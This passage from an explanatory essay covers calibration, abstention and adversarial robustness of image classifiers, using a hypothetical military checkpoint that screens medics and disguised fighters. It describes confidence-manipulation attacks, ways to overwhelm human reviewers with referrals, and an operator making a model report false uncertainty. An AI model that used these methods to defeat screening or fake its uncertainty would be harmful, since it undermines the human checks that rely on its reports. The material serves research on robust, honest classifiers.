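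The same update gives one algorithm's false negative rates as 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men. The false negatives are people whom the software judged too young, though not necessarily children. For example, a 26-year-old whom it judged to be 24 would fail a check set at 25. The rates also do not measure what happens when adults try to look younger. An adult could also hold up a child's photograph, and an accurate age estimator would then give the child's age.

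## Why the classifier is confident when it is wrong

In 2021 the US Air Force disclosed that an experimental target-recognition program had been right about 25% of the time, though its confidence was 90%, according to Air Force Times. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson called the program "confidently wrong" and blamed its training data. The usual remedy is to add images from other angles, but armed forces often have many images of one kind, such as drone footage, and very few of any other.

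The targets were undisguised missiles rather than people, and Simpson gave only round numbers, but a gap of 65 percentage points is far too large to result from rounding. The new angle explains why accuracy was so low, but not why confidence was so high.

### Measuring the gap

The usual measure of such gaps is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort a classifier's answers into bins by confidence, find the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the differences, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

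ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in the bin / all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The table gives an invented example with 1,000 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 100 | 60% | 58% | 2 points |
| 70–90% | 200 | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| 90–100% | 700 | 97% | 90% | 7 points |

The ECE is 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.7 × 7, or 6.7 percentage points. If the Air Force program's average confidence was 90%, its ECE was at least 65 points.

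A low ECE does not make a classifier useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated without using the image. If 900 of every 1,000 people at a checkpoint are civilians, a classifier that labels everybody "protected" at 90% confidence has an ECE of zero and misses all 100 fighters.

### Training continues after the labels are right

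Part of the overconfidence comes from cross-entropy, the usual training objective, which gives an image a penalty of −ln(*q*) when the network assigns probability *q* to its correct label. Softmax never gives exactly 100%, so the penalty never reaches zero. Even after the network labels all its training images correctly, it can reduce the penalty by becoming more confident. With two labels, the penalty for a correctly labelled image depends on how far the correct label's logit exceeds the other.

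| Difference between logits | Confidence | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.0003 |

The network can move down one row by doubling the numbers in its last layer, which doubles every logit. Doubling them teaches it nothing new about coats or rifles, but also raises its confidence about people who were not in the training images. With doubled logits, it would label the man with a rifle under a medic's coat "protected" with 99.8% confidence instead of 95%.

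Suppose the network labels 90 of 100 new people correctly, always with a difference of 2 between the logits. The average penalty is 0.33. Doubling the logits lowers the penalty from 0.13 to 0.02 for each of the 90 but raises it from 2.1 to 4.0 for each of the other ten, so the average rises to 0.42. Larger logits therefore make the probabilities worse on new people. Training does not correct this, because the network no longer makes any mistakes on the training images.

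*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) describes a 110-layer network trained to sort small photographs into 100 categories. Late in training, the penalty on test images rose while the share of wrong labels fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who chose the most accurate version would therefore have chosen an overconfident one. Deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors, as did networks trained with less weight decay, which discourages large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim to prove that these features cause overconfidence.

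Newer networks behave similarly. In *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) followed two image classifiers and a language model through training. In all three, the ECE was lowest at an early stage, and further training increased it while improving accuracy only slightly. One of the image classifiers was best calibrated after 60 of 200 passes through the training images. The researchers separated the images it classified with high confidence at that point from those it classified with low confidence. By the end of training, its confidence was almost as high for the low-confidence group as for the other.

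A checkpoint classifier trained in the same way might have low confidence about an odd-looking coat early in training and become more confident later. Stopping early would keep its confidence low but reduce accuracy somewhat. Xie and colleagues instead continued training with an added penalty for moving too far from the early predictions, and report lower calibration errors than with competing methods.

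### Confidence far from the training images

A classifier can also be confident about images that are nothing like its training images. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a common family whose units pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative numbers with zero.

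1. As long as no unit switches between zero and positive, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. The images that produce the same pattern of switched-on units form a region. A network has finitely many units, so it has finitely many regions.
2. Take an image and multiply all its pixel values by a number *α* that keeps growing. The resulting points lie on a straight line. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it, so the line cannot leave a region and come back. It must eventually enter a last region and stay there.
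3. In that region, each logit is a fixed slope times *α*, plus a constant.
4. Unless the largest slope is shared by two labels, the logit with that slope pulls ahead of the others without limit, and softmax gives its label a probability that approaches 100%.

Suppose that in the last region the logit for "protected" exceeds the logit for "threatening" by 0.5*α* + 0.2. The confidence rises from 77% when *α* is 2 to 99.5% when it is 10 and 99.996% when it is 20, even though the network has received only larger numbers and no new evidence about the person.

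A real image cannot go that far because each pixel has to stay between black and white, so the theorem does not apply directly to photographs. To find out how much this limit helps, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until four networks were 99.9% confident about them. They then set every pixel brighter than white to white. Depending on the network, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still got a confidence above 95%.

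Ordinary photographs of things a classifier was not trained to recognize had a weaker effect. A network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 80% on pictures of house numbers, even though none of its ten labels could have been right, compared with 95% on pictures of the animals and vehicles.

The proof covers networks built from piecewise linear parts. It does not automatically apply to vision transformers, the design behind many current models, because they contain other operations. Hein and colleagues also proved that an older kind of classifier, which scores an image by its distance from stored examples, gives all labels nearly equal probabilities when the image is far from every example. High confidence on strange images therefore depends on the classifier's design.

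A fighter in an unfamiliar uniform might be far from the training images in this sense, but one in a medic's coat is probably close to many of them, because they include real medics. That closeness would explain the network's confidence about him without a theorem.

### Correcting confidence with one number

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a simple correction, removes most of the overconfidence on ordinary images. It divides all the logits by the same positive number, *T*, before softmax. A *T* above 1 lowers confidence, and a *T* below 1 raises it. Developers leave the network unchanged and choose the *T* that gives the lowest average penalty on labelled images kept out of training.

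In the example with 100 new people, the doubled logits differed by 4, so the network was 98% confident in answers that were right 90% of the time. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1.82 reduces the difference to 2.2 and the confidence to 90%. The table gives some of Guo and colleagues' results.

| Images | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs in 100 categories | 16.53% | 1.26% |
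| 200 species of birds | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| Photographs in 1,000 everyday categories | 5.48% | 1.86% |

Temperature scaling cannot correct a wrong label, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest. With only two labels, it also doesn't change how people rank by the network's confidence in their labels, so a network that was more confident in its label for a disguised fighter than for a real medic still will be.

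Suppose a medic and a disguised fighter both get logits of 0.5 for "threatening" and 3.5 for "protected". The classifier gives each a 5% probability of being threatening, which is below the guard's threshold of 20%, so he lets both through. A temperature of 2 raises the probability to 18%, which is still below the threshold. A temperature of 3 raises it to 27%, and the guard stops both. He would get the same result without temperature scaling if he lowered his threshold from 20% to about 1.5%.

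### When the conditions change

Guo and colleagues assumed that the images used to choose the temperature come from the same source as those the classifier will be used on later. Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when they don't by applying 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each to two standard collections of photographs. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE when the distortion was mild. The ECE rose significantly as the distortion grew stronger, but temperature scaling was still better than no correction. In a separate test on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, nearly every other method they tried did better than temperature scaling.

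The best method for strongly distorted photographs was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities from several separately trained networks. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. An ensemble helps when its members disagree. If three networks give "protected" probabilities of 99%, 95% and 40%, the average is 78%, which might be low enough for a guard to take a second look. But if all three have learned to rely on medics' coats, they might give a disguised fighter 99%, 98% and 99%, and the average would still be about 99%.

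These experiments are several years old and used artificial distortions, but the Pentagon's Project Maven has operated in changing real-world conditions. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

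Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and the author of a book on Maven, gave a newer account in a 2026 interview with The Wire China. She said that algorithms that worked well enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, they failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell intact tanks from tanks that had lost their turrets. Detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The scores began to recover after the military collected new satellite images and the suppliers retrained the algorithms, but this took time. Manson did not give a new overall figure, but she said that accuracy in recognising Chinese vessels was still lower than anyone would want.

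She also said that the Maven team struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no baseline for human performance. The 84% is therefore best taken as the result of one comparison, not a general measure of how well analysts perform. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, adds that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. Shabibi found no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate.

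These figures show that accuracy can fall by half or more when the weather or the landscape changes. They do not include Maven's confidence, so they cannot show whether it was overconfident, as the Air Force program was. If confidence stays the same when accuracy falls, users get no warning. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) attributes the number in its title to a Pentagon official.

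### Models that compare images with captions

Models like CLIP label a picture by finding the closest caption. Developers can adapt such a model without retraining all of it, but some adaptations make its confidence less reliable. In prompt tuning, developers replace the ordinary words around a label, such as "a photo of a", with numbers learned from a few labelled pictures. *M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) found that models adapted this way are typically underconfident about the categories in those pictures and overconfident about new ones. If developers tuned a model on medics and soldiers and later added "aid worker" to the labels, the model might be too confident when it used the new label.

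Other methods adapt the model during use, from unlabelled pictures. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty*, tested four of these methods on CLIP with a collection of difficult photographs. On the photographs that the model labelled the same way before and after adaptation, accuracy could not have changed, but average confidence rose by 9 to 30 percentage points and the ECE by 9 to 20 points. They reduced the ECE by raising the temperature separately for each picture until the model was as uncertain as it had been before adaptation. This removes the confidence that adaptation added, but not any overconfidence the model already had.

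CLIP can give a high score to a wrong label even without adaptation. In *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025) therefore also compared the picture with other pictures of the category CLIP had chosen. On five collections of photographs, this method found mistakes better than CLIP's own probabilities, with or without temperature scaling, and needed as few as ten example pictures per category. At a checkpoint, it might catch a fighter labelled "medic" who looked little like the medics in the examples, but a fighter in a convincing medic's coat would resemble them and pass.

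### Stated and internal confidence

Models that give written answers to questions about images have two kinds of confidence. Stated confidence is the number the model writes when a user asks how sure it is. Internal confidence is the average probability the model assigned to the pieces of text in its answer while generating them. Users who see only the written answer can see only the stated confidence.

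Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested small vision-language models on 100 photographs of food. The models had to choose the right dish from four options, first with clear pictures and then with pictures degraded in six ways, such as blur, glare and darkness. The stated confidence of one model, Qwen2-VL with two billion parameters, averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition. Its accuracy fell from 99% on the clear pictures to 22% on the darkest ones, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, but its stated confidence on the darkest pictures still averaged 87%.

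To test whether confidence could separate right answers from wrong ones, Ferdous calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

| Pictures | Accuracy | Score for stated confidence | Score for internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe blur | 93% | 57% | 96% |
| Strong glare | 87% | 69% | 91% |
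| Moderate darkness | 92% | 61% | 92% |
| Severe darkness | 22% | 68% | 62% |

Internal confidence was much more useful in the first three rows, although each of these scores rests on only 7 to 13 wrong answers. In severe darkness, it did little better than chance. It fell by only about 6 percentage points there, while accuracy fell by 77. The second model, SmolVLM, rarely gave a usable number when asked for its confidence. Its internal confidence was a weaker guide than Qwen2-VL's and also failed in severe darkness. Ferdous recommends checking a picture's brightness and quality before passing it to the model, since neither kind of confidence is a reliable warning.

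Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, with a *T* of 0.5 chosen on clear pictures. It cut the ECE on clear pictures from 9.0% to 0.2%, but raised it from 65.0% to 75.6% on the darkest ones. On clear pictures the model was right 99% of the time but its confidence was only about 90%, so the best correction was to raise its confidence. If each answer is treated as a choice between right and wrong, a *T* of 0.5 raises 90% to 98.8%, close to the actual accuracy. But it also raises the model's 87% confidence on the darkest pictures to 97.8%, when only 22% of those answers were right. No single temperature could have suited both kinds of picture, because the model's confidence was nearly the same on both.

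Both models are small, and the largest current models may behave differently. Ferdous cites a 2025 study by Borszukovszki and colleagues in which three much larger commercial models also stated too much confidence, and their calibration worsened as image quality fell. Those models are now several generations old. The companies did not give the researchers access to the models' internal probabilities, so the study could not compare those probabilities with the stated confidence.

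### Testing calibration without disguised people

Pictures of blurred food and snow-covered tanks are poor substitutes for pictures of disguised people. Blur, snow, dust and darkness mostly remove evidence, while a disguise also adds evidence for the wrong label. When the man at the checkpoint carried his rifle openly, the logit for "threatening" was 2.5 higher than the logit for "protected". If dust hid most of the rifle, the difference might shrink to 0.5 and the probability of "threatening" might fall from 92% to 62%, so the guard would still stop him. The medic's coat made the logit for "protected" 3.0 higher instead. A classifier could be well calibrated on dusty pictures and still be 95% confident that the man in the coat is protected.

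Testing on footage from the checkpoint itself may not reveal the classifier's errors, because someone has to label who was really a medic, and a fighter whose disguise worked on the day may also fool the labeler. In the earlier example, 60 of the 150 people in medics' coats were fighters. If reviewers label all 150 as medics, and the classifier called them all "protected" at 95% confidence, its measured accuracy is 100% and it appears slightly underconfident. Developers who chose a temperature from these pictures would raise the classifier's confidence that people in medics' coats are protected, although only 60% of them are medics.

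Operators can avoid this problem by testing the classifier on volunteers in staged disguises, because they know who the volunteers are. Suppose 50 volunteers carry rifles under medics' coats, and the classifier labels 45 of them "protected" at an average confidence of 95%, so its accuracy on this group is 10%. If the operators added these 50 pictures to 5,000 ordinary ones on which the classifier was perfectly calibrated, the overall ECE would still be less than one percentage point. They would have to report the disguised group separately for readers to see how overconfident the classifier was on it.

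Temperature scaling could not fix this overconfidence either. With two labels, confidence in the chosen label never falls below 50%, however high the temperature, so it would still be far above the 10% accuracy on the volunteers. A temperature high enough to bring confidence on the volunteers close to 50% would also bring it close to 50% for every real medic.

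## Letting the classifier decline to answer

A classifier with only two labels has to call everyone protected or threatening, however poor the image. Abstention lets it withhold a label, in which case a human usually checks the person. This helps against disguise only if the classifier abstains on a fighter in a medic's coat but still labels most real medics.

### Low confidence and unfamiliar images

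The simplest rule is to abstain whenever confidence is below a threshold. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes such a system by its coverage, the share of images it answers, and its selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. One network that sorted small photographs into ten categories was wrong about 5% of the time when it answered every image, and about 0.5% of the time when it answered only the 80% it was most confident about.

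The rule assumes that wrong answers get lower confidence than right ones. With a 90% threshold, the checkpoint classifier would abstain when dust hid most of a man's rifle and left it only 62% confident that he was threatening. It would still answer for the man in the medic's coat, because it is 95% confident that he is protected. A 96% threshold would send him to the guard, along with every real medic who gets 95% confidence.

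Another rule is to abstain when an image is unlike the training images, even if confidence is high. The software compares the image's features with those of the training images and abstains if the distance between them exceeds a set limit. A common measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much the training images' features vary and which features tend to vary together. If medics' coats had an average brightness of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.05, a coat with a brightness of 0.55 would be five standard deviations away, and the software might abstain.

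Declining to classify unfamiliar images can catch some of those on which networks are confident without good reason, such as random noise or a kind of uniform missing from the training set. But this rule assumes that dangerous images look unfamiliar. It could let through a fighter in an ordinary medic's coat and send a real medic to the guard because the coat is a new style.

### Conformal prediction

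Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of a single one, and guarantees how often the set includes the right label. Suppose the operators want the set to include the right label at least 99% of the time. They first collect 999 labelled pictures that the network did not train on.

1. For each picture, they calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label. A high score means the network did badly.
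2. They sort the scores and take the 990th smallest, because 990 is 99% of 999 + 1. Suppose it is 0.8.
3. For a new picture, they put a label in the set if its score would be at most 0.8, meaning that the network gives it a probability of at least 20%.

If the set contains exactly one label, the system uses it. Otherwise it abstains. The man who carries his rifle openly has a 92% probability of being threatening, so his set contains only "threatening". The man whose rifle is mostly hidden by dust has probabilities of 62% and 38%, so his set contains both labels and the system abstains.

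The guarantee holds for any network, however badly calibrated, as long as the new picture and the 999 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 1,000 pictures was equally likely. The new picture's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest.

Disguise breaks this assumption. If the operators collected their pictures before any fighters wore coats, and 60 of the next 1,000 people are disguised fighters, nearly all of those 60 will get a set containing only "protected". The sets will then include the right label about 93% of the time instead of 99%. The operators could get a guarantee for fighters as a group by calibrating on them separately, but it would cover only fighters who dress like those in the calibration pictures.

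Conformal prediction can withstand an engineered pattern if the pattern's effect is limited. If the operators could prove that no allowed pattern raises a score by more than 0.1, they could raise the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.9 and keep the 99% guarantee. Any label with a probability of at least 10% would then enter the set, so the system would abstain more often. The effect of a change of clothes has no such limit. The medic's coat raised the man's score for "threatening", his correct label, from 0.08 to 0.95, which is above even the higher cut-off.

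### The bird-or-bicycle contest

Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest for classifiers that never make a confident mistake. Each classifier would receive a picture and answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would have the complete code and the trained model, and could submit any picture, including a new photograph. An attack would succeed if every human judge agreed that the picture clearly showed a bird and the classifier answered "bicycle", or the reverse.

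The classifier could abstain on every picture an attacker submitted. The rules required correct answers on 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures, so that entrants couldn't win with a program that always abstained. The first classifier to survive 90 days of attacks would win half the prize money, and a single confident mistake would disqualify it.

The organisers chose birds and bicycles because people can tell them apart in almost any picture and ordinary classifiers already did so perfectly on normal test images. They began with a warm-up using attacks fixed in advance. The leaderboard in the project's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, includes these results, all for accuracy at 80% coverage.

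| Entry | Ordinary pictures | Rotated and shifted | Pixel attack (SPSA) | Pixel attack (Boundary) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, September 2018 | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last entry appeared to solve the warm-up. But Brown and colleagues had planned an open contest because they expected many entries to do well against the fixed attacks and fail against others.

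The open contest seems never to have started. In an April 2020 note preserved by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open source software, the organisers said they were verifying the last entry and preparing to launch. Ecosyste.ms' *openphilanthropy/unrestricted-adversarial-examples issues and pull requests* shows that users later asked whether the organisers had abandoned the project. In December 2025, a listing of *unrestricted adversarial examples* still gave September 2020 as the date of the last change to the code. The perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how the winning classifier would have performed against people free to submit any picture.

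### PQ learning and the Rejectron algorithm

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) approached the same problem mathematically, asking what a classifier can guarantee when an adversary can choose any new images. A classifier that must always answer can guarantee nothing, because an adversary who finds one image it gets wrong can submit that image repeatedly. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the classifier abstain, and let it examine a batch of the new images, without labels, before deciding which ones to abstain on.

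They call this PQ learning, where P is the source of the training images and Q is the source of the new ones. A PQ learner must rarely give wrong answers on images from Q and rarely abstain on images from P. No fixed limit on abstentions is possible for images from Q, because they may be nothing like the training images.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, takes labelled training images, an equal number of unlabelled new images, a tolerance ε and a family of possible rules.

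1. It finds a rule *h* in the family that labels all the training images correctly.
2. It looks for another rule in the family that agrees with *h* on every training image but disagrees with it on as many of the new images as possible.
3. If the two rules disagree on more than a share ε of the new images, it abstains on every image where they disagree, and repeats step 2 with the images that remain. Otherwise it stops and uses *h* for the rest.

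Suppose every rule in the family classifies people as threatening if they visibly carry a straight object longer than some cut-off. In the training pictures, protected people carry objects up to 40 cm long and threatening people carry objects of 80 cm or more, and *h* has a cut-off of 60 cm. A cut-off just above 40 cm would fit the training pictures equally well. If ε is 1% and 5% of the new people carry objects between 40 and 60 cm long, Rejectron abstains on them. It also abstains on people carrying objects between 60 and 80 cm long if they make up more than 1% of the new people.

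Goldwasser and colleagues assume that the true rule is in the family, so, like *h*, it fits all the training images. If *h* were wrong on more than a share ε of the remaining new images, the algorithm could have picked the true rule in step 2 and would not have stopped. So when it stops, *h* is wrong on at most a share ε of those images. The algorithm also never abstains on a training image, so it seldom abstains on new images from the same source.

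With probability at least 1 − δ, the rate of wrong answers on Q is at most 2ε and the rate of abstentions on P is at most ε, if the tolerance is

ε = √(8*d* ln(2*n*) / *n*) + 8 ln(16/δ) / *n*

where *n* is the number of training images and *d* is the family's VC dimension, the largest number of images that its rules can label in every possible combination. For cut-offs on length, *d* is 1. With 100,000 training images and δ at 1%, ε is about 3.2%, so at most 6.4% of the new images get a wrong answer. A neural network can easily have a VC dimension of a million or more, and the same guarantee would then require over 200 billion training images. For the networks in actual use, the theorem is an argument for the approach and not a safety certificate.

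Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simple version of the algorithm on handwritten letters. In one test, an adversary found letters that the classifier got wrong and repeated them many times. In another, the training set contained only lowercase letters, and the new images included capitals. The algorithm was highly accurate on the letters it classified, and it abstained mostly on the repeated letters and the capitals. A method that evaluates each image separately would miss the repetition, since each copy looks normal.

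Because the algorithm needs a batch of new images, it would not help the guard against the first fighters who try a new trick. The operators could run it on each day's pictures in the evening and use the result the next morning. Goldwasser and colleagues also warn that the classifier may abstain more often for some groups than for others. If a training set contains few people from some group, they advise collecting more pictures of that group, or not using machine learning, instead of relying on abstention.

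*Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) improved the method by giving each abstention a fixed penalty. Its algorithm does about as well as one that knows which images the adversary altered and abstains on exactly those. If an adversary alters 60 of 1,000 images and the penalty for an abstention is a tenth of that for an error, the alterations add at most the penalty for six errors, plus a term that shrinks as the number of images grows.

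All the earlier algorithms needed impractical amounts of computation, even for rules that divide the data with one flat boundary. In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024) found efficient algorithms for several simple families of rules, but they assumed that the training data follow a standard distribution such as the bell curve. Photographs do not. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) extended Rejectron to sequences of actions, such as driving. Their system imitates an expert and stops when one of a few alternative policies, all consistent with the expert's recorded behaviour, would act differently.

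### When the picture does not settle the label

The contest and PQ learning both assume that the picture determines the correct label. Goldwasser and colleagues state explicitly that, in their model, a fixed function gives each image its true label, during training and afterwards. They note that this suits the detection of illegal images, because US law on what makes an image illegal considers only the image itself. The assumption does not suit protected status, because a medic and a well-disguised fighter can produce the same picture.

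In the example with straight objects, a fighter who hides his rifle under a coat has a visible object length of zero. Every cut-off in the family labels him "protected", so Rejectron finds no disagreement and does not abstain. In a version of the contest with medics and fighters, the human judges would agree that the same man was a medic. His picture would not count as an attack, and the classifier would get credit for answering "protected".

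Goldwasser and colleagues also studied the case where even the best rule in the family is wrong on a share η of images. No algorithm can then guarantee a combined rate of errors and abstentions below some constant times √η. If 60 of 1,000 people are fighters who look exactly like medics, η is 6% and √η is about 24%, so a small share of perfect disguises can weaken the guarantee for everybody.

If the classifier declined to answer for everyone in a medic's coat, the guard would still have to tell medics from fighters, and would need something other than the picture to do it.

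### Attacks on confidence

A confidence threshold is useful against imperfect disguises, which leave the classifier unsure. Suppose a fighter's coat fits badly and the classifier labels him "protected" with only 70% confidence. If the threshold is 90%, the guard checks him. He could try to raise the confidence with an engineered pattern, which is easier than changing the label because the classifier already favors "protected".

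Galil and El-Yaniv developed an attack of this kind. It changes pixels slightly to raise the network's confidence in wrong answers and lower its confidence in right ones, and it shrinks any change that would flip the label. Accuracy stays the same, so monitoring accuracy alone would not reveal the attack. In one example, a network was more confident about a correctly labelled tank than about binoculars it had mistaken for a tank, and the attack reversed that order. At the strongest setting, which still changed the images very little, about 20% of the network's most confident answers were wrong. The attack also worked against ensembles and against SelectiveNet, a network trained specifically to abstain.

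Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024), in *Calibration Attacks*, compared four attacks that change a classifier's confidence but not the label it assigns. The attackers could see only the network's outputs. The table gives the results for ResNet-50, a widely used network, on small photographs in 100 categories. Its accuracy stayed at 88.1% throughout.

| Attack | Average confidence | Calibration error | Average queries per image |
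|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 5.2% | – |
| Raise all confidence | 99.6% | 12.4% | 16 |
| Lower all confidence | 46.5% | 54.0% | 74 |
| Raise it for wrong answers, lower it for right ones | 50.2% | 60.6% | 73 |
| Set it at random | 51.4% | 55.8% | 69 |

Raising all confidence had the smallest effect on the calibration error, because the network was already right most of the time and high confidence was usually justified. It may still be the most dangerous of the four for abstention, because confidence averaged 99.6% and a confidence threshold would refer almost none of the network's mistakes to a human.

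To raise confidence only for wrong answers, an attacker has to know which answers are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv call this requirement a weakness when their attack is used on a large scale. A fighter meets it because he knows that "protected" is the wrong label for him. But he controls only his own appearance, so he cannot lower the classifier's confidence about the medics behind him in the queue. Both studies changed image files directly, and a printed pattern would be somewhat less effective when captured by a camera.

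Obadinma and colleagues then tested defences against the attack that raises confidence for wrong answers and lowers it for right ones. Some of the results for the same network and photographs are below.

| Defence | Accuracy | Calibration error before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 3.4% | 64.3% |
| Adversarial training | 79.0% | 3.5% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial training on confidence attacks | 84.2% | 4.8% | 50.4% |
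| AAA, which adjusts the outputs to mislead attackers | 88.0% | 3.8% | 22.5% |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 5.1% | 21.8% |

Compression scaling, Obadinma and colleagues' own method, did best. It moves low confidence scores into a higher range, on the assumption that an accurate classifier's low scores are probably caused by an attacker. It would be a poor choice for a checkpoint, because the fighter in the badly fitting coat gets a low score for good reason, and compression scaling could raise that score above the threshold.

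Newer work has found similar weaknesses in other kinds of model. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports attacks that lower the confidence language models state in words. In most cases the attacks increased GPT-4's calibration error, but they could make Llama-3's calibration look better because that model is overconfident. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) extends calibration attacks to networks that classify items by their links to each other. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) describes an attack that changes a vision-language model's confidence without changing its answer.

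Defences have also improved. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) describes a training method that gave CLIP higher accuracy and lower calibration error than earlier methods did under a strong attack that could change each pixel by less than 1% of its range. *CalCErt* (2026) describes how to calculate a limit on how much calibration can worsen under changes of a given size, without retraining the model. The paper reports tests in 220 settings, all with medical images. Both defences apply to small changes in pixels, and a fighter's coat changes the image by more than that.

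### Why detecting an attack is almost as hard as resisting it

A system could abstain when it finds signs that someone has tampered with the image, rather than when it judges the label unreliable. Detecting tampering is also difficult, although it seems easier than labelling the altered image correctly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten such detectors and showed how to evade all of them. Some failed even against attackers who did not know that a detector was there.

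Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the two tasks are closely linked. Suppose a system answers correctly on an ordinary picture, and on every version of it within a distance ε it either answers correctly or abstains. From this system, one can build a classifier that never abstains and is right on every version within ε/2:

1. Give the altered picture to the system. If it answers, use that answer.
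2. If it abstains, search all pictures within ε/2 of the altered one for a picture on which it does answer, and use that answer.

The search always succeeds, because the original picture is within ε/2 of the altered one and the system answers it. Any picture the search finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, and every answer the system gives within that distance is correct.

The search would take far too long with a real neural network, so the classifier is not practical. Tramèr uses it to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. If a detector's designers report 90% success against changes of up to 8 brightness levels out of 255, that implies a classifier with 90% accuracy against changes of up to 4 levels. The best classifiers at the time reached about 79% on the same photographs. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier far better than any that existed, although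 none of their designers had claimed such a breakthrough. Other researchers had already broken many of these detectors.

The 12 results could be true if a slow classifier can be much better than a fast one. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because the evidence suggests that a lack of training data limits robustness more than a lack of computing power does, and his construction needs no extra data.

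Attacks on confidence are even harder to detect. Obadinma and colleagues tested three detectors by how often they ranked an attacked image as more suspicious than an unaltered one, where guessing would score 50%. One detector, SpectralDefense, scored 100% against an ordinary attack aimed at the label. When the same method targeted confidence instead, it scored 70.5% if the attack lowered confidence and 52.3% if the attack raised it. But it scored 94.2% when the attacker raised confidence using full knowledge of the network, perhaps because that method left clearer traces.

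### Forcing the system to abstain

Abstention also gives an adversary a new target, the people who check the referred cases. Suppose the checkpoint classifier normally abstains on 50 of 1,000 people a day, and a guard needs five minutes to check each one. The guard can check 96 people in an eight-hour shift. If 100 unarmed accomplices also arrive with long bundles or half-covered faces, and the classifier abstains on all of them, the guard has 150 people to check. If he chooses 96 at random and lets the rest through, a fighter among the 150 has a 36% chance of avoiding the check.

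The accomplices risk little, because they carry no weapons and may have broken no rule. They do not need engineered patterns, although these would probably work. Obadinma and colleagues started with images that ResNet-50 classified with 90% confidence, and needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower that confidence by ten points, compared with 36.5 to raise it by ten points. An attack designed on a different type of network still lowered ResNet-50's average confidence from 91.6% to between 73% and 78%, which would put many people below a 90% threshold.

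The theory offers no protection against this. Under Brown and colleagues' rules, a classifier could abstain on every attack without penalty. Kalai and Kanade do penalize abstention, but the limit they prove grows in proportion to the number of images the adversary alters, so 100 accomplices can cause about 100 extra checks.

The people who run the system can also misuse abstention. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) considers an operator who makes a model report false uncertainty, and proposes a way for outsiders to verify that the model's abstentions are genuine. At a checkpoint, a dishonest operator could use false uncertainty to delay people from one village and blame the software.

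The operators can easily notice when many accomplices arrive, because referrals triple in a day, whereas fighters in good disguises cause no referrals. The operators could add guards or close the barrier until the queue clears. They might also be tempted to lower the threshold from 90% to 65%, which would shorten the queue but let the fighter in the badly fitting coat, whom the classifier labels "protected" at 70%, walk through without a check.

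## Training and certifying classifiers against attack

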